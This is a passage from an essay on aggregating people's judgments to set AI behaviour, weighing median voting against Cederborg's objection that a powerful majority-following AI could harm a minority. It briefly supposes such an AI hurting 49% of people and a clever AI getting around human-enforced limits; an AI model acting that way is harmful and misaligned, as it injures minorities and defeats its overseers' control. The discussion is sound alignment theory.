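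Much of this is compatible with using a median. Choosing how cautious a system should be with one kind of request doesn't require a theory of what all humanity wants, and negotiators who agree that a chatbot should warn people about medicines still have to decide how strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgments from the standard that makes its behaviour right, so a median can be used to combine judgments without defining what is right.

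Hypothetical agreement gives a lot of influence to whoever judges what people would agree to, and counting actual answers is easier to check. But the objection is partly right, because a median comes with no reasons to support it. If the voters are poorly informed, the result will be too, so it would help to let them question experts and affected people before they answer, as participants in deliberative polls do.

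### What a solid majority could do

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a powerful AI that acts on the wishes of billions of people and always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would do it, regardless of how weak the majority's preference was or how much the minority suffered.

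In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority won't risk a civil war over it, and constitutions limit what an elected government can do. A sufficiently powerful AI could let that majority persecute the minority without risking a war or sacrificing anything.

One proposed remedy is to have people's representatives negotiate as if a random draw would decide whose vote counts, which would give the majority a reason to compromise. But the remedy rewards threats. Suppose one person in 100 wants everyone else to suffer a loss of 100. A 1% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of 1 for each of the others, so each would give up as much as 1 to prevent it. If that person wanted to inflict a loss of 1,000, each would give up as much as 10.

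Allowing only actions that make nobody worse off doesn't work either, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off. Cederborg concludes that the problem is building an AI that does what a group wants, because such an AI gives individuals no meaningful say over its goals for them.

The best reply is to limit what the vote can decide. On the medicine question, the worst a majority can do is choose a level that suits other people badly. The developer can remove levels that would put anyone in serious danger, and a later vote can reverse a mistake.

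That reply works only while people can enforce the limits, and Cederborg expects a clever AI to be good at getting around them. Meeting Black's conditions wouldn't help. Suppose the axis is the share of the world's resources that a minority may keep. Even if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median is zero if 51% of people want the share to be zero. Requiring a 90% majority would protect larger minorities but not the smallest ones. For an AI with that much power, Cederborg's objection seems right, and neither the median nor any other rule that always follows the majority should determine its whole objective.
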